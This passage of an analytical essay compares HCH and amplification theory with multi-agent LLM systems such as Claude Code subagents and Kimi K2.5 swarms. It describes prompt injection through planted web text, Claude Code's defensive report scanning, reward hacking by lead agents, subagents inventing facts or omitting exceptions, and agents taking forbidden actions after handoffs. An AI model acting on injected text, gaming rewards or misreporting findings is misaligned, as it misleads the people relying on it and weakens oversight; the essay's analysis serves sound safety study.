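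If subagents can start their own subagents, they can check their findings before reporting to the lead agent. For example, a subagent that reviews code can start a verifier for each bug it finds and leave the false alarms out of its report.

Checking fits HCH well, because Hugh can ask a copy "Is this claim true?" like any other question. He would choose which claims to doubt, though, while a workflow checks the claims specified in its script. The contest between attempts is less like HCH, since the judge only picks a winner, and a good idea about rounding would be lost if it appeared only in the losing attempt.

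### A qualification that goes missing

Suppose the lead agent in the refund session sends a subagent to find out how long after a payment the shop can issue a refund through its payment provider. The subagent reads two of the provider's pages. The main page on refunds gives a limit of 180 days, but a footnote on the other page sets a limit of 30 days for bank debits.

```
Found:     Refunds are possible for 180 days after payment.
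           Bank debits are an exception, with a limit of 30 days.

Reported:  Refunds are possible for 180 days after payment.

Built:     if days_since_payment <= 180: allow_refund()
```

The subagent may have had a sensible reason for leaving out the exception. The brief didn't mention bank debits, so the subagent couldn't be sure that the shop accepted them.

The lead agent can't detect the omission by reading the report, because the report answers the question and would look the same if the provider had no exception. Any tests the lead agent writes from the report will pass. The mistake appears when a customer who paid by bank debit asks for a refund on day 45.

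*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) gives a real example. An agent learned from a phone app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask, kept trying to log in with the wrong username and failed the task.

In the refund example, the lead agent could resume the subagent and ask whether the limit applies to every payment method. The subagent would still have the footnote in its history and could answer at once, whereas a new subagent would have to find the footnote again and might miss it. But the lead agent would have to suspect that payment methods matter to ask about them. It could ask a more general question, such as "What exceptions or doubts did you leave out?", without suspecting anything specific, and this would take only one short exchange. The answer can't recover anything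 that the subagent never read or that was lost when the harness compacted its history. Explore subagents can't be resumed.

It takes less work to ask for exceptions in the brief. In a workflow, the required format could include a field for them. The subagent could still write "none", but it would have to consider the question first.

The closest measurements of such losses come from other kinds of handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests whether a firm restriction survives when one agent passes work to the next. In one set of 120 cases, the handoff was a summary that left responsibility for an approval unclear. The restriction survived in 65.8% of those cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 30.8%.

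*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measures the information lost when a lead agent writes briefs for a coding subagent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent knew a detail that the program needed, such as the name of a field, but never passed it on. This is a minimum, because the count excludes details that reached the subagent only after it had written the code. Programs for compliance review scored 0.18 on average when such a detail was lost and 0.44 otherwise.

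### What it costs to look closer

A lead agent that doesn't trust a report could read the subagent's whole transcript, but transcripts can be long. Garg was reorganising part of a .NET program when the lead agent suggested checking on its four subagents, and he agreed. The tool it used returned a subagent's full transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens of tool output and intermediate reasoning. The same thing happened at a second check.

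The transcripts used tokens, and they also stayed in the lead agent's context window, where they took some of the model's attention away from every later decision. When Garg asked the lead agent to review the session, it rated the status checks as more wasteful than all the work the four subagents had duplicated. He had no token counts for individual calls and treats that ranking as a hypothesis. Running the subagents in parallel did save time. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5½ minutes, so they finished in about 12 minutes instead of the roughly 25 they would have taken in sequence.

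Garg came to think that subagents help mainly by keeping material out of the lead agent's context window, and less by saving time. He told his lead agent not to poll running subagents and never to fetch a full transcript to answer a small question. He also told it to prefer two to four subagents at a time, though he doesn't expect that number to suit everyone.

His conclusion seems right for long sessions, but the process that keeps 40 log files out of the lead agent's context also excluded the footnote about bank debits. Asking the subagent a follow-up question is usually a better compromise than reading its transcript, since it adds a few sentences to the context rather than thousands.

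### Answers that spread through the tree

The bad answers described so far are accidental mistakes, and each affects only the parents above it. Writers on HCH have also worried about answers that are especially likely to be repeated.

Christiano's early example includes a virus-like answer, which cousin_it called a "universal answer". It satisfies the definition of HCH because Hugh repeats it once he has read it, so the machine has predicted him correctly. Christiano thought that someone has to work to rule out such answers rather than count on a method to avoid them automatically.

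In a finite tree, the questions can't loop, so some node has to write the bad answer first. Critics of HCH have described how that could happen. A copy far down the tree ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument for it. If the argument is persuasive, her parent passes it on, and so does the next parent, whether or not it is true. Nobody has to intend harm, because over many layers the parents' choices about what to repeat favour whatever is most persuasive.

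The number of these messages that reach the top depends heavily on the size of the tree. Christiano's tree with ten levels has a billion people at the bottom. If 1% of them send such a message, that makes ten million messages, each of which must pass through eight parents to reach the person at the top. If each parent passes on one message in ten, the expected number that arrive is 0.1. If each passes on half, it is about 39,000. The person at the top reads only ten answers, so there would not be room for them all, and the most persuasive would get through. A tree in Claude Code with three layers and five subagents per node has 125 subagents at the bottom and two parents on the way up. With the same percentages, the expected number is about 0.01 if each parent passes on one in ten, and 0.3 if each passes on half. The percentages are invented, but they show why this worries people who think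 about HCH more than people who use Claude Code.

Hugh's copies could still mislead each other, even though they have the same aims, and so no motive to do it, and can check every claim as often as they like. Well-meaning people also leave out evidence against their own answers, and the copies who do the checking can be persuaded too. Experiments would help more, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how persuasively someone argues that it works.

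Deployed agents are exposed to prompt injection, a problem Hugh doesn't have. Their subagents read web pages and files written by strangers, who can plant text meant for any agent that reads it. The planted text might tell the agent to ignore its task or to report that the user has approved something.

### How Claude Code treats a report

Since version 2.1.210, Claude Code has scanned each subagent's final report before the parent reads it. The scan looks for three kinds of text:

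| Text in the report | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| An imitation of a tag that only the harness produces | Adds a backslash so that it reads as ordinary text, and puts a warning line above the report |
| A line that imitates the start of a user's or assistant's turn | Adds a backslash, with no warning |
| A mention of permission settings, such as the option to skip permission checks | Leaves the text as it is, but adds the warning line |

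A report also arrives under a header that identifies it as a subagent's output and includes a notice that any instructions or claims of approval in it carry no authority from the user. For instance, if a subagent reports that the user has agreed to delete an old database, the lead agent should not treat this as permission. Any attempt to delete the database must also pass the session's usual permission checks.

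In a workflow, a script can put one subagent's result into another subagent's brief. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agents' actions, Claude Code marks such a brief as text that a script computed, so the classifier doesn't mistake it for a request from the user.

The scan never removes or rewords anything, and it doesn't determine whether text is malicious or whether a report is true. It wouldn't mark the sentence about 180 days, or a false claim that a well-known software library is unsafe and the shop should switch to another, if a subagent had read that claim on an attacker's web page and believed it.

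The header doesn't help much with a false claim either. It is an instruction not to take orders from a report, but the lead agent asked for facts and has to use them. The reader of cousin_it's universal answer also believes it rather than obeying it as an order. A subagent can't repeat what is on the attacker's page if it can't open the page, and Anthropic warns that the scan is no substitute for limiting what a subagent can reach.

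### How often a lead agent catches errors

Cemri and colleagues examined 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 types of failure, which they grouped into poor design of the system or task, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking. Many of the systems had a checker that did very little. For example, when a system called ChatDev wrote a chess program, its checker confirmed that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall objective improved success by 15.6%. A checker that tests the wrong thing would fail with any model, but the failure rates are probably out of date because the models were older than today's.

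Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more controlled comparison. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and the same total number of tokens. In the "independent" design, several agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together without comparing them. In the "centralized" design, a lead agent gave out the work and checked the results. In the "decentralized" design, the agents debated with each other and had no leader. These are the rates of each type of error:

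| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Lead agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Accumulated errors in calculation | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Failures of coordination | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

The lead agent helped most with forgotten information, probably because it reads every report and can use one to fill a gap in another. It couldn't have helped with the bank debits, because the exception wasn't in any report. When Kim and colleagues let subagents message each other as well as the lead agent, coordination failures rose to 12.4%. That design is closer to strong HCH, and the extra channels gave the agents more chances to misunderstand each other.

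The best-known result from this study is that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents but only 4.4 under a lead agent. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. The share of tasks failed differed much less between designs, at 53.4% for a single agent, 53.7% with a lead agent and 63.0% for independent agents. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as efficiency, the growth in errors didn't significantly predict success.

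Their measure of factual errors is more useful here. Designs in which a lead agent or other agents cross-checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction was 31.4% in financial analysis, where many of the answers are numbers and easy to check. Agents working independently made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. But the average budget was 4,800 tokens per trial for all the agents together, far less than one subagent in Claude Code may use, so these percentages may not hold for longer tasks.

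A lead agent may also notice a problem and fail to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs. The typical error passed through five recorded steps between its origin and the first visible symptom. Most often, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one group of runs, facts an agent made up took a median of five steps to surface, while misread observations took 8.5. Misread observations may take longer to surface because they resemble real evidence.

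Some of those runs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator keeps a ledger of the team's progress. The ledger recorded a problem in 41% of the failed runs, usually because the agents were repeating the same steps, but the orchestrator's response didn't solve it. In another system, CaptainAgent, 20% of the failures began when the manager gave the group the wrong task. All 95 runs failed, so the study can't measure how often an orchestrator catches an error in time to save the run.

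Several subagents can also make the same error look well supported. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants a false statement in one agent's instructions and tracks how many of the others adopt it. In its model, an agent is more likely to accept a claim each time it hears it. If one report has a 20% chance of convincing the lead agent, and each further report has the same chance, three reports have a chance of

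1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

The lead agent is treating the three subagents' reports as three pieces of evidence, which would be reasonable if the subagents had found the claim separately. If they all read the same web page, the lead agent has only one piece of evidence.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar distinction. An error in one subagent's work can stay local if the lead agent compares its report with independent evidence, but it spreads to the whole tree if the lead agent puts it in every brief. The paper suggests corrupting one worker's input and delaying another worker, then seeing whether the lead agent can tell missing, late and conflicting evidence apart. The refund example would make a good test. One subagent would get the provider's pages with the footnote about bank debits, another would get them without it, and the lead agent would have to notice that the reports disagree.

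## Which model does the work at each level, and how it was trained

In HCH, the writer of an answer and the parent who reads it are both copies of the same person, Hugh. He knows roughly how far to trust the answer because he knows how careful he is. A lead agent is in that position only if its subagents share its model and have similar instructions and tools, and often they don't. When Anthropic tested its Research system in 2025, Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

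According to *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as lead agents, a lead agent specifies a role, a model, a set of tools and a context, such as the brief, for each new subagent. In HCH, only the context varies, because every copy of Hugh has the same job, mind and computer.

### How Claude Code chooses a subagent's model

By default, a subagent in Claude Code runs on the same model as the agent that started it, according to Anthropic. Claude can choose another model when it starts the subagent, and users can set one in the subagent's definition. A nested subagent follows its immediate parent, not the main conversation. In Anthropic's example, the main conversation runs on Opus and starts a code reviewer on Haiku, a smaller model:

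```
Main conversation          Opus
└── Code reviewer          Haiku  (set by the user)
    ├── Explore            Haiku  (same as its parent)
    └── General-purpose    Haiku  (same as its parent)
```

So one weak node makes its whole branch weak, unless someone chooses otherwise.

The Explore subagent has moved closer to HCH. In 2025 it ran on a smaller model than the lead agent, but it now normally runs on its parent's model. The exception is Claude Fable. For users with a Claude subscription, Fable's Explore subagent runs on Opus, which is less capable than Fable.

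Users can set an effort level for each type of subagent, so two subagents on the same model can do different amounts of reasoning. Setting a lower level resembles giving a copy of Hugh less time.

Subagents' tools vary more than their models do. Every subagent except a fork lacks a few tools, such as the one for starting a workflow, and background subagents lack more. The Explore and Plan subagents can't edit files. A fork has the same model and tools as its parent, so it is the closest thing in Claude Code to a copy of Hugh.

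### A weaker copy, fewer tools or a different role

Missing tools matter least. A copy of Hugh without internet access would still have Hugh's judgment, and could tell the parent what to look up. Lacking the Agent tool is more serious, because a copy who can't delegate has to handle a hard question alone, as happens at the depth limit.

A weaker model is harder to compensate for, since its parent may not know what it has missed. Amplification allows the person in charge to consult models less capable than she is, but it matters how they are weaker. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky says he would trust an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points nearly as much as Christiano himself. He would not trust an imitation that only passes for human in conversation, because it could have any fault that a human can't detect.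 Haiku and Opus are separate models, so nobody can assume that Haiku thinks like a slightly less capable Opus.

A role can come from a prompt or from training. A role set by a prompt is much like a longer question. Hugh could start a question with "Review this as if a stranger wrote it", and his copy would review it as Hugh would. In Claude Code, however, the user or Anthropic usually writes the role prompt, not the parent. Training changes the worker itself, so if engineers train one copy to lead and another to search, the two will stop answering alike, and the tree will no longer extend any single worker's judgment.

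### HCHᴾ and max-HCHᴬ

Since no real machine can be Hugh, Christiano defined versions of HCH for learning algorithms that engineers could build:

- HCHᴾ is a predictor's guess at what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ is the output that a reinforcement learner gives when it tries to get the best evaluation from a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.

A reinforcement learner tries different outputs and learns to produce the ones that score well.

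To approximate HCHᴾ, engineers would have Hugh answer questions, such as why an online checkout has become slow, with the current predictor's help, and then train the predictor on his answers. Rafael Harth, in a comment on Christiano's post, described this as a series of training rounds that starts with a prediction of Hugh's unaided answers. HCHᴾ is the limit of the series, so no finite number of rounds is certain to reach it.

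Christiano warned that HCHᴾ differs from a predictor's guess at what HCH would say. HCHᴾ will generally be the worse predictor of HCH's answers, but it is easier to build because nobody has answers from HCH to train on, whereas Hugh can already consult a predictor.

In max-HCHᴬ, the learner proposes an explanation for the slow checkout, and Hugh scores it instead of writing his own. Before scoring it, he can ask the same learner for help, for example whether the server logs support the explanation. The learner can therefore give answers Hugh would never have thought of, as long as he can recognise a good one with help.

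Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable as its underlying learner, but that HCHᴾ probably couldn't match its predictor. He also thought that making the human, Hugh, more cautious would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

### Where today's models fit

AI companies generally train their models by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes both stages for an open model of the same name from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company started with an earlier model that had learned to predict about 15 trillion tokens of text. It continued this training with text and images, then trained the model on examples of good answers, and finally used reinforcement learning.

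A model trained to predict text is somewhat like the P in HCHᴾ. But HCHᴾ requires the answers of one person who consulted the model while writing them, and the training text comes from a great many people, most of whom weren't consulting it. The examples of good answers don't come from such a person either. The Kimi Team generated them with two earlier Kimi models and some in-house expert models, and had people annotate the data.

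The reinforcement learning stage is closer to max-HCHᴬ, since the model learns to produce whatever scores well. The Kimi Team uses a fixed rule to score tasks with checkable answers, and other models to judge open-ended tasks on criteria such as helpfulness and attention to instructions. People chose the rules and criteria, but nobody in Hugh's position scores each answer after consulting the learner. Both of Christiano's definitions depend on a human who consults the machine, and that person is missing from both stages.

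### How Kimi K2.5 learned to lead

Most of the lead agents described so far delegate by following instructions in a prompt. K2.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning to delegate. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the lead agent can create an "agent swarm" of up to 100 subagents, which have no predefined roles and can together make up to 1,500 tool calls.

The Kimi Team trained only the lead agent. The subagents ran on checkpoints, versions of the model saved earlier in its training, which the team kept fixed. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a Moonshot AI help page, compares this to a football team in which only the coach is trained. The lead agent received a subagent's report in the same way as a search result.

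The team made this choice for two reasons. First, a subagent can do badly even when the swarm's answer is right, or do well even when the answer is wrong, so it is unclear which subagents to reward. Second, training the whole swarm at once tends to be unstable.

The lead agent's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measures how good the final result is. When trained on that alone, the lead agent often falls back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. So r_parallel rewards it for starting subagents. An agent could exploit this by starting lots of pointless ones, so r_finish rewards subtasks the subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counted.

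The team also limited time, measured in "critical steps". At each stage, these are the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the lead agent takes one step to start three subagents, which take 12, 7 and 5 steps. The total is 25 steps, but only 13 are critical. Adding a fourth subagent that takes ten steps would leave the critical count at 13, unless it took over some of the slowest subagent's work. If the three subagents had shared the work evenly, with eight steps each, the count would have been nine.

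The team wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts didn't include instructions to work in parallel.

The swarm did better than K2.5 working alone on all three sets of tasks that the team tested:

| Task | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp: facts that are hard to find on the web | 60.6 | 78.4 |
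| WideSearch: broad searches for many facts | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own set of very large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. But these figures compare a team with a single agent, so they don't separate the benefit of training the lead agent from the benefit of having subagents at all. On BrowseComp, a single K2.5 that discarded its old context scored 74.9, which closed most of the gap with the swarm. The best evidence that the training itself helped is that accuracy rose steadily during training, as the lead agent learned to run more work in parallel.

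K2.5's frozen subagents are copies of an earlier model, as are the assistants in each round of amplification. The assistants in amplification help a person or a model that stands in for one, whereas K2.5's subagents help a model being trained to score well.

Moonshot has since released larger systems. Kimi K2.6 allows 300 subagents and 4,000 steps (Chenchen Zhang, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, 2026), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

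### Training the subagents too

A lead agent that trains with frozen subagents learns to manage an earlier version of itself. If the finished model plays both roles, its subagents will behave differently from the ones it trained with. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise K2.5 for this in *From Delegation to Coordination*. At Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, they trained one model in both roles at the same time.

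They then had to work out how to assign credit among the agents, a problem the Kimi Team had avoided. Suppose ten subagents work on the board-members query. Nine return accurate lists and one invents a director, but the lead agent notices the error and gives the right answer. If all the agents share credit for the answer, training rewards the subagent that made up a name, and it would penalise the nine accurate subagents if the lead agent missed the error.

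Wu and colleagues use a judge model to label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge sees the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the subagent's search results. The label then determines how the outcome of the whole run affects that subagent:

| Label | Run scored above average | Run scored below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Reward | No change |
| Neutral | Reward | Penalty |
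| Harmful | No change | Penalty |

"Average" here means the average of several runs on the same question. If the judge is less than 80% confident that a report is helpful or harmful, the label becomes neutral.

On BrowseComp, this method was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than training in which all the agents shared the credit. It also needed 24.5% fewer critical steps, though Wu and colleagues did not reward speed. They hypothesize that the lead agent needs to repeat fewer searches when it gets more reliable reports.

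*Recursive Agent Optimization*, from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, extends joint training to deeper trees. The same rule scores the agent at every node:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its subtasks that succeeded)

When λ is 0.4, an agent that solves its task and has two of its three subtasks succeed gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × ⅔, or about 1.27. Because the bonus depends on the share of subtasks that succeed, not the number, an agent can't raise its reward just by starting more subagents. The researchers set λ to zero when the model already delegated enough without a bonus.

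Researchers trained a small model on a crafting game in which making one item requires other items, which need ingredients of their own. Training allowed six layers of subagents, but in tests the agents delegated up to ten levels deep and solved much harder tasks than those they had trained on. In the earlier test of Recursive Language Models, a second layer never improved the score, so models may need training before they benefit from depth. However, the game favours recursion because every recipe already shows how to divide the task.

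*Recursive Agent Optimization* is the closest match to HCH's structure among the trained systems, because every node has the same model and the same kind of goal. It also resembles max-HCHᴬ, but its copies of the model help the agent that produces the answer, while those in max-HCHᴬ help the human who judges it. Its judge is either an exact check or another model, and works without the copies. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* comes closer to max-HCHᴬ by training a single model to split tasks, solve them and write the criteria for judging them. The researchers tie those criteria to verified outcomes, but still no human judge consults the model.

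It isn't clear how much of this applies to the best-known products. In Chenchen Zhang's review of 84 papers and other sources up to 4 May 2026, Kimi was the only industrial system whose makers disclosed training the lead agent with reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how Codex and Claude Code delegate, but Zhang found no disclosure of whether they train their models to do it.

### Whether a team's work trains the next single model

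Distillation, the other half of Christiano's scheme, would train one model on a team's final answers, without the briefs and reports. Christiano modeled this on AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible moves and finds better ones than its neural network would suggest without the search. The network then learns to suggest those moves, so the next search starts from a better network.

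The methods for training lead agents and subagents don't include this step. Like amplification, they put a better model back into the team, but they train that model to fill one role in a team rather than to replace the whole team.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) does train models on records of earlier runs. The tasks come in a chain, and an agent has to unlock each one before it can go on. It should then hand the rest of the chain to a new recursive call. The researchers turned a teacher model's successful runs into 7,705 training examples, including 1,594 that stop right after a handover, and trained two models on them. The skill this transfers from the teacher to the two models is knowing when and how to recurse.

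Moonshot already has most of what full distillation would need. It generates example answers with earlier models, and in its work on images it also turns successful runs into new training examples. It could do the same with a swarm's final answers. But the sources it names for its example answers are individual models, so it is unclear whether any came from a swarm.

Some answers are also poor training data for distillation. A model trained on the answer to the board-members query would memorise a list of directors, some of whom would soon leave. It would gain more from an explanation of how to find the cause of a slow checkout, which would still be useful the next time a checkout was slow.

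The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo's training also has an outside check that Christiano's scheme lacks. Yudkowsky pointed out this difference in his exchange with Christiano, and added that amplification can only reach conclusions that its starting judgment would eventually lead to with more thinking. Christiano agreed, but expected people to eventually converge on good enough answers. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by training on questions with known answers, which limits their method to questions whose answers someone can already check.

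### Whether HCH's structure makes a system safe

It is tempting to think that a tree like this must be safe because each worker means well and has only a small job. Whether that follows depends on what the worker is like, and people who write about HCH have pictured the worker in three ways:

- Bob does short jobs for an online marketplace. He gets a question, thinks briefly, asks other workers about parts of it and answers. The tree is supposed to be safe because Bob is well-intentioned and reasons like a human.
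- A safety team writes a table of 100 million questions. For each one it lists the subquestions to ask and gives simple code to combine the answers. The "worker" only looks things up, so safety depends on the table.
- The team writes a manual on how to divide questions safely, and Bob studies and follows it. Safety depends mostly on the manual and on the team's tests of people who use it.

Bob without a manual is the most reassuring picture, but it gives the weakest argument. Many well-meaning Bobs could accidentally hand control to a dangerous process, because none of them would see what the whole tree was doing. A table or manual could prevent that if whoever wrote it had foreseen the problem, but they would have to foresee a great deal. A table can also fail on a spelling mistake that Bob would read past.

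Deployed agents are closest to Bob with a manual. But most of the advice in Anthropic's prompts for Research is about getting good answers at a reasonable cost. Claude Code has some safety rules, such as the notice that a subagent's report carries no authority from the user, but they address particular dangers and don't amount to an argument that the whole tree is safe.

Even if HCH were proven safe, a trained system might not approximate it closely enough to be safe too. There is little reason to expect K2.5 to approximate it that closely, because the Kimi Team trained its lead agent to succeed at tasks rather than to reproduce what a person would say with help.

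Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about a similar inference. Yudkowsky argued that if good people each operated one small part of a computer, and none could see what the program did, their goodness wouldn't carry over to the program. Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thought that systems become dangerous through specific optimisation pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents that aren't optimising for anything harmful, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation together, and that the plan would then fail.

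Training a lead agent to delegate deserves particular scrutiny by Christiano's standard, because it puts optimisation pressure on how the parts combine. K2.5 gives a harmless example. The Kimi Team froze its subagents, so training couldn't have made them worse, but the team still needed a special reward to discourage the lead agent from starting useless ones.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly send phone signals. Training that rewards only solved cubes won't remove the extra behaviour. Giving a swarm shared credit has a mild version of this flaw, because a subagent can be rewarded for an invented director as long as the final answer is right.

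Christiano's scheme attracted Yudkowsky because an exact imitation of a person would have no such extras. Christiano didn't think exact imitation was plausible and didn't want to rely on it. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer could examine how a weaker agent reached its decisions, and that other techniques could find situations where an agent would behave badly. He considered both problems hard.

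### Readable briefs and reports

A more modest argument for the structure is that it makes work easier to check, whatever kind of node is used. Delegation requires agents to write down what they want and what they found, usually in language that people can read. A single agent that works for hours leaves one enormous transcript, while a team's work comes in smaller pieces, each with a brief, a report and the evidence behind it. The judge model that Wu and colleagues use relies on this division to assess one report without following the entire run. The same approach could work with Haiku, K2.5 or a mixture of models.

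That judge is also given the correct answer, which nobody has when a user asks something new. A report can be readable and still omit important information, as the report about the 180-day refund limit did.

Intervening in a team's work is also harder than reading about it. Chenchen Zhang cites Anthropic's concern that subagents make it harder for users to understand a task and steer it while it is under way. None of the papers in the survey trains agents to remain easy to steer. A user with 20 subagents working in the background probably could not read every brief and report before the last subagent finished.

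## Whether delegation adds ability or only spends more tokens

Those 20 subagents also use a lot of tokens. In HCH, dividing the work is supposed to let a tree of people who each have little time solve problems that none of them could solve alone. A lead agent with subagents may beat a single agent for the same reason, or only because the team used more tokens.

### The doubt in 2023

Christiano defended agents built from language models in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, posted on 31 July 2023. The parts of such an agent solve tasks that people can understand and exchange messages that people can read. He thought this was an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, partly because the agent could reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models.

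Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted in the comments that factored cognition helped at all. This means splitting a task into sub-problems and handing them to sub-processes, as the early agent Auto-GPT did. He distinguished it from prompt engineering, by which he meant any wording that gets a model to think more productively. He knew of no task where factored cognition beat good prompting, unless someone had contrived the task to favor it, and he asked for examples. He expected companies to get capable agents by training them end to end in complicated environments.

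Christiano conceded that complex agents had added little so far, but said that simple decompositions and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, already mattered. He gave a 50% chance that "context-hiding decomposition", in which each sub-process sees only its own part of the task, would obviously improve performance by about as much as chain of thought does. He had no strong view on more complex decompositions "unless context length is a serious limitation".

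Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its designers had shown that it did worse without some of its parts. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company able to train the underlying model would get the same result with much less scaffolding. Companies have since combined training with scaffolding. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, as Habryka expected, and part of that training taught the model to delegate.

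### What Anthropic measured in 2025

Anthropic's account of its Research feature gave the kind of example Habryka had wanted. Willison had been sceptical of multi-agent systems, but wrote that the account had convinced him of their value. The account's three best-known numbers measure different things.

The team of agents scored 90.2% higher on Anthropic's internal research test than its lead model, Claude Opus 4, did alone. This gain is relative, so a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19% would count as a 90% gain.

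The second figure comes from BrowseComp, where Anthropic reports that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

The third figure is token use. *Multi agent research system*, a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent run about 15 times as many. So a team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent.

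If that ratio held on the internal test, Opus 4 alone used about a quarter of the team's tokens. Anthropic doesn't report how it would have done with four times as many, or with a chance to clear its context window between companies. The 90.2% therefore combines the effects of extra tokens, fresh context windows and whatever the decomposition added. The BrowseComp analysis can't separate these effects either, because it shows only that token use and success are correlated. An agent that divides a question well can also put more tokens to good use. How much a token helps also depends on the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent* reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

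### One agent against several on the same budget

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for comparing a team of agents with a single agent. Beating a single agent shows that the team adds something only if the single agent used at least as many tokens. If a single agent does as well as the team with no more tokens, that is enough to show that the team adds nothing.

In one example from his audit of nine earlier studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a majority vote among five independent answers scored 74.7%. The vote also took less computation, because the debaters had already given those five answers before they began to debate. Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 of the comparisons that also included a vote or something like it, but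 in 53 of those the advantage disappeared under that comparison. Compared with votes and matched budgets, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and many of the systems held debates and didn't delegate, so this average doesn't settle how well lead agents perform.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested a design closer to a lead agent with subagents. A planner splits a question into independent subtasks, workers solve them in parallel, and an aggregator combines the answers. Another design passes the work along a chain. Every design had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and require combining several facts. These are the average percentages of correct answers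 for four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Parallel subtasks | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The teams outperform the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. From 500 tokens up, the single agent does better on average, and it often uses less of its allowance than the teams do. The design most like delegation scores below the single agent at all of these larger budgets.

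Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M the messages that agents write after reading it. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A report can't contain more information about the answer than its author had to work from. So an agent that has the whole context and uses it perfectly will do at least as well as one that has only reports.

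Real models don't use their context perfectly, so Tran and Kiela tested the effect of degrading it by replacing some of the text given to Qwen3-30B with random tokens. The single agent was still ahead with 30% of the text replaced, but the chain of agents was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences, which are more like the clutter in a long agent session, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

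The theorem also assumes an agent that has all of C, and no such agent exists when the material is larger than any context window. Engineers most want subagents in that case, but Tran and Kiela's experiment doesn't cover it because they used short text questions without tools.

Kim and colleagues tested longer tasks with tools, using models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet families. Their average success rates depended heavily on the type of task:

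| Task | Single agent | Lead agent with subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: a junior analyst's work | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
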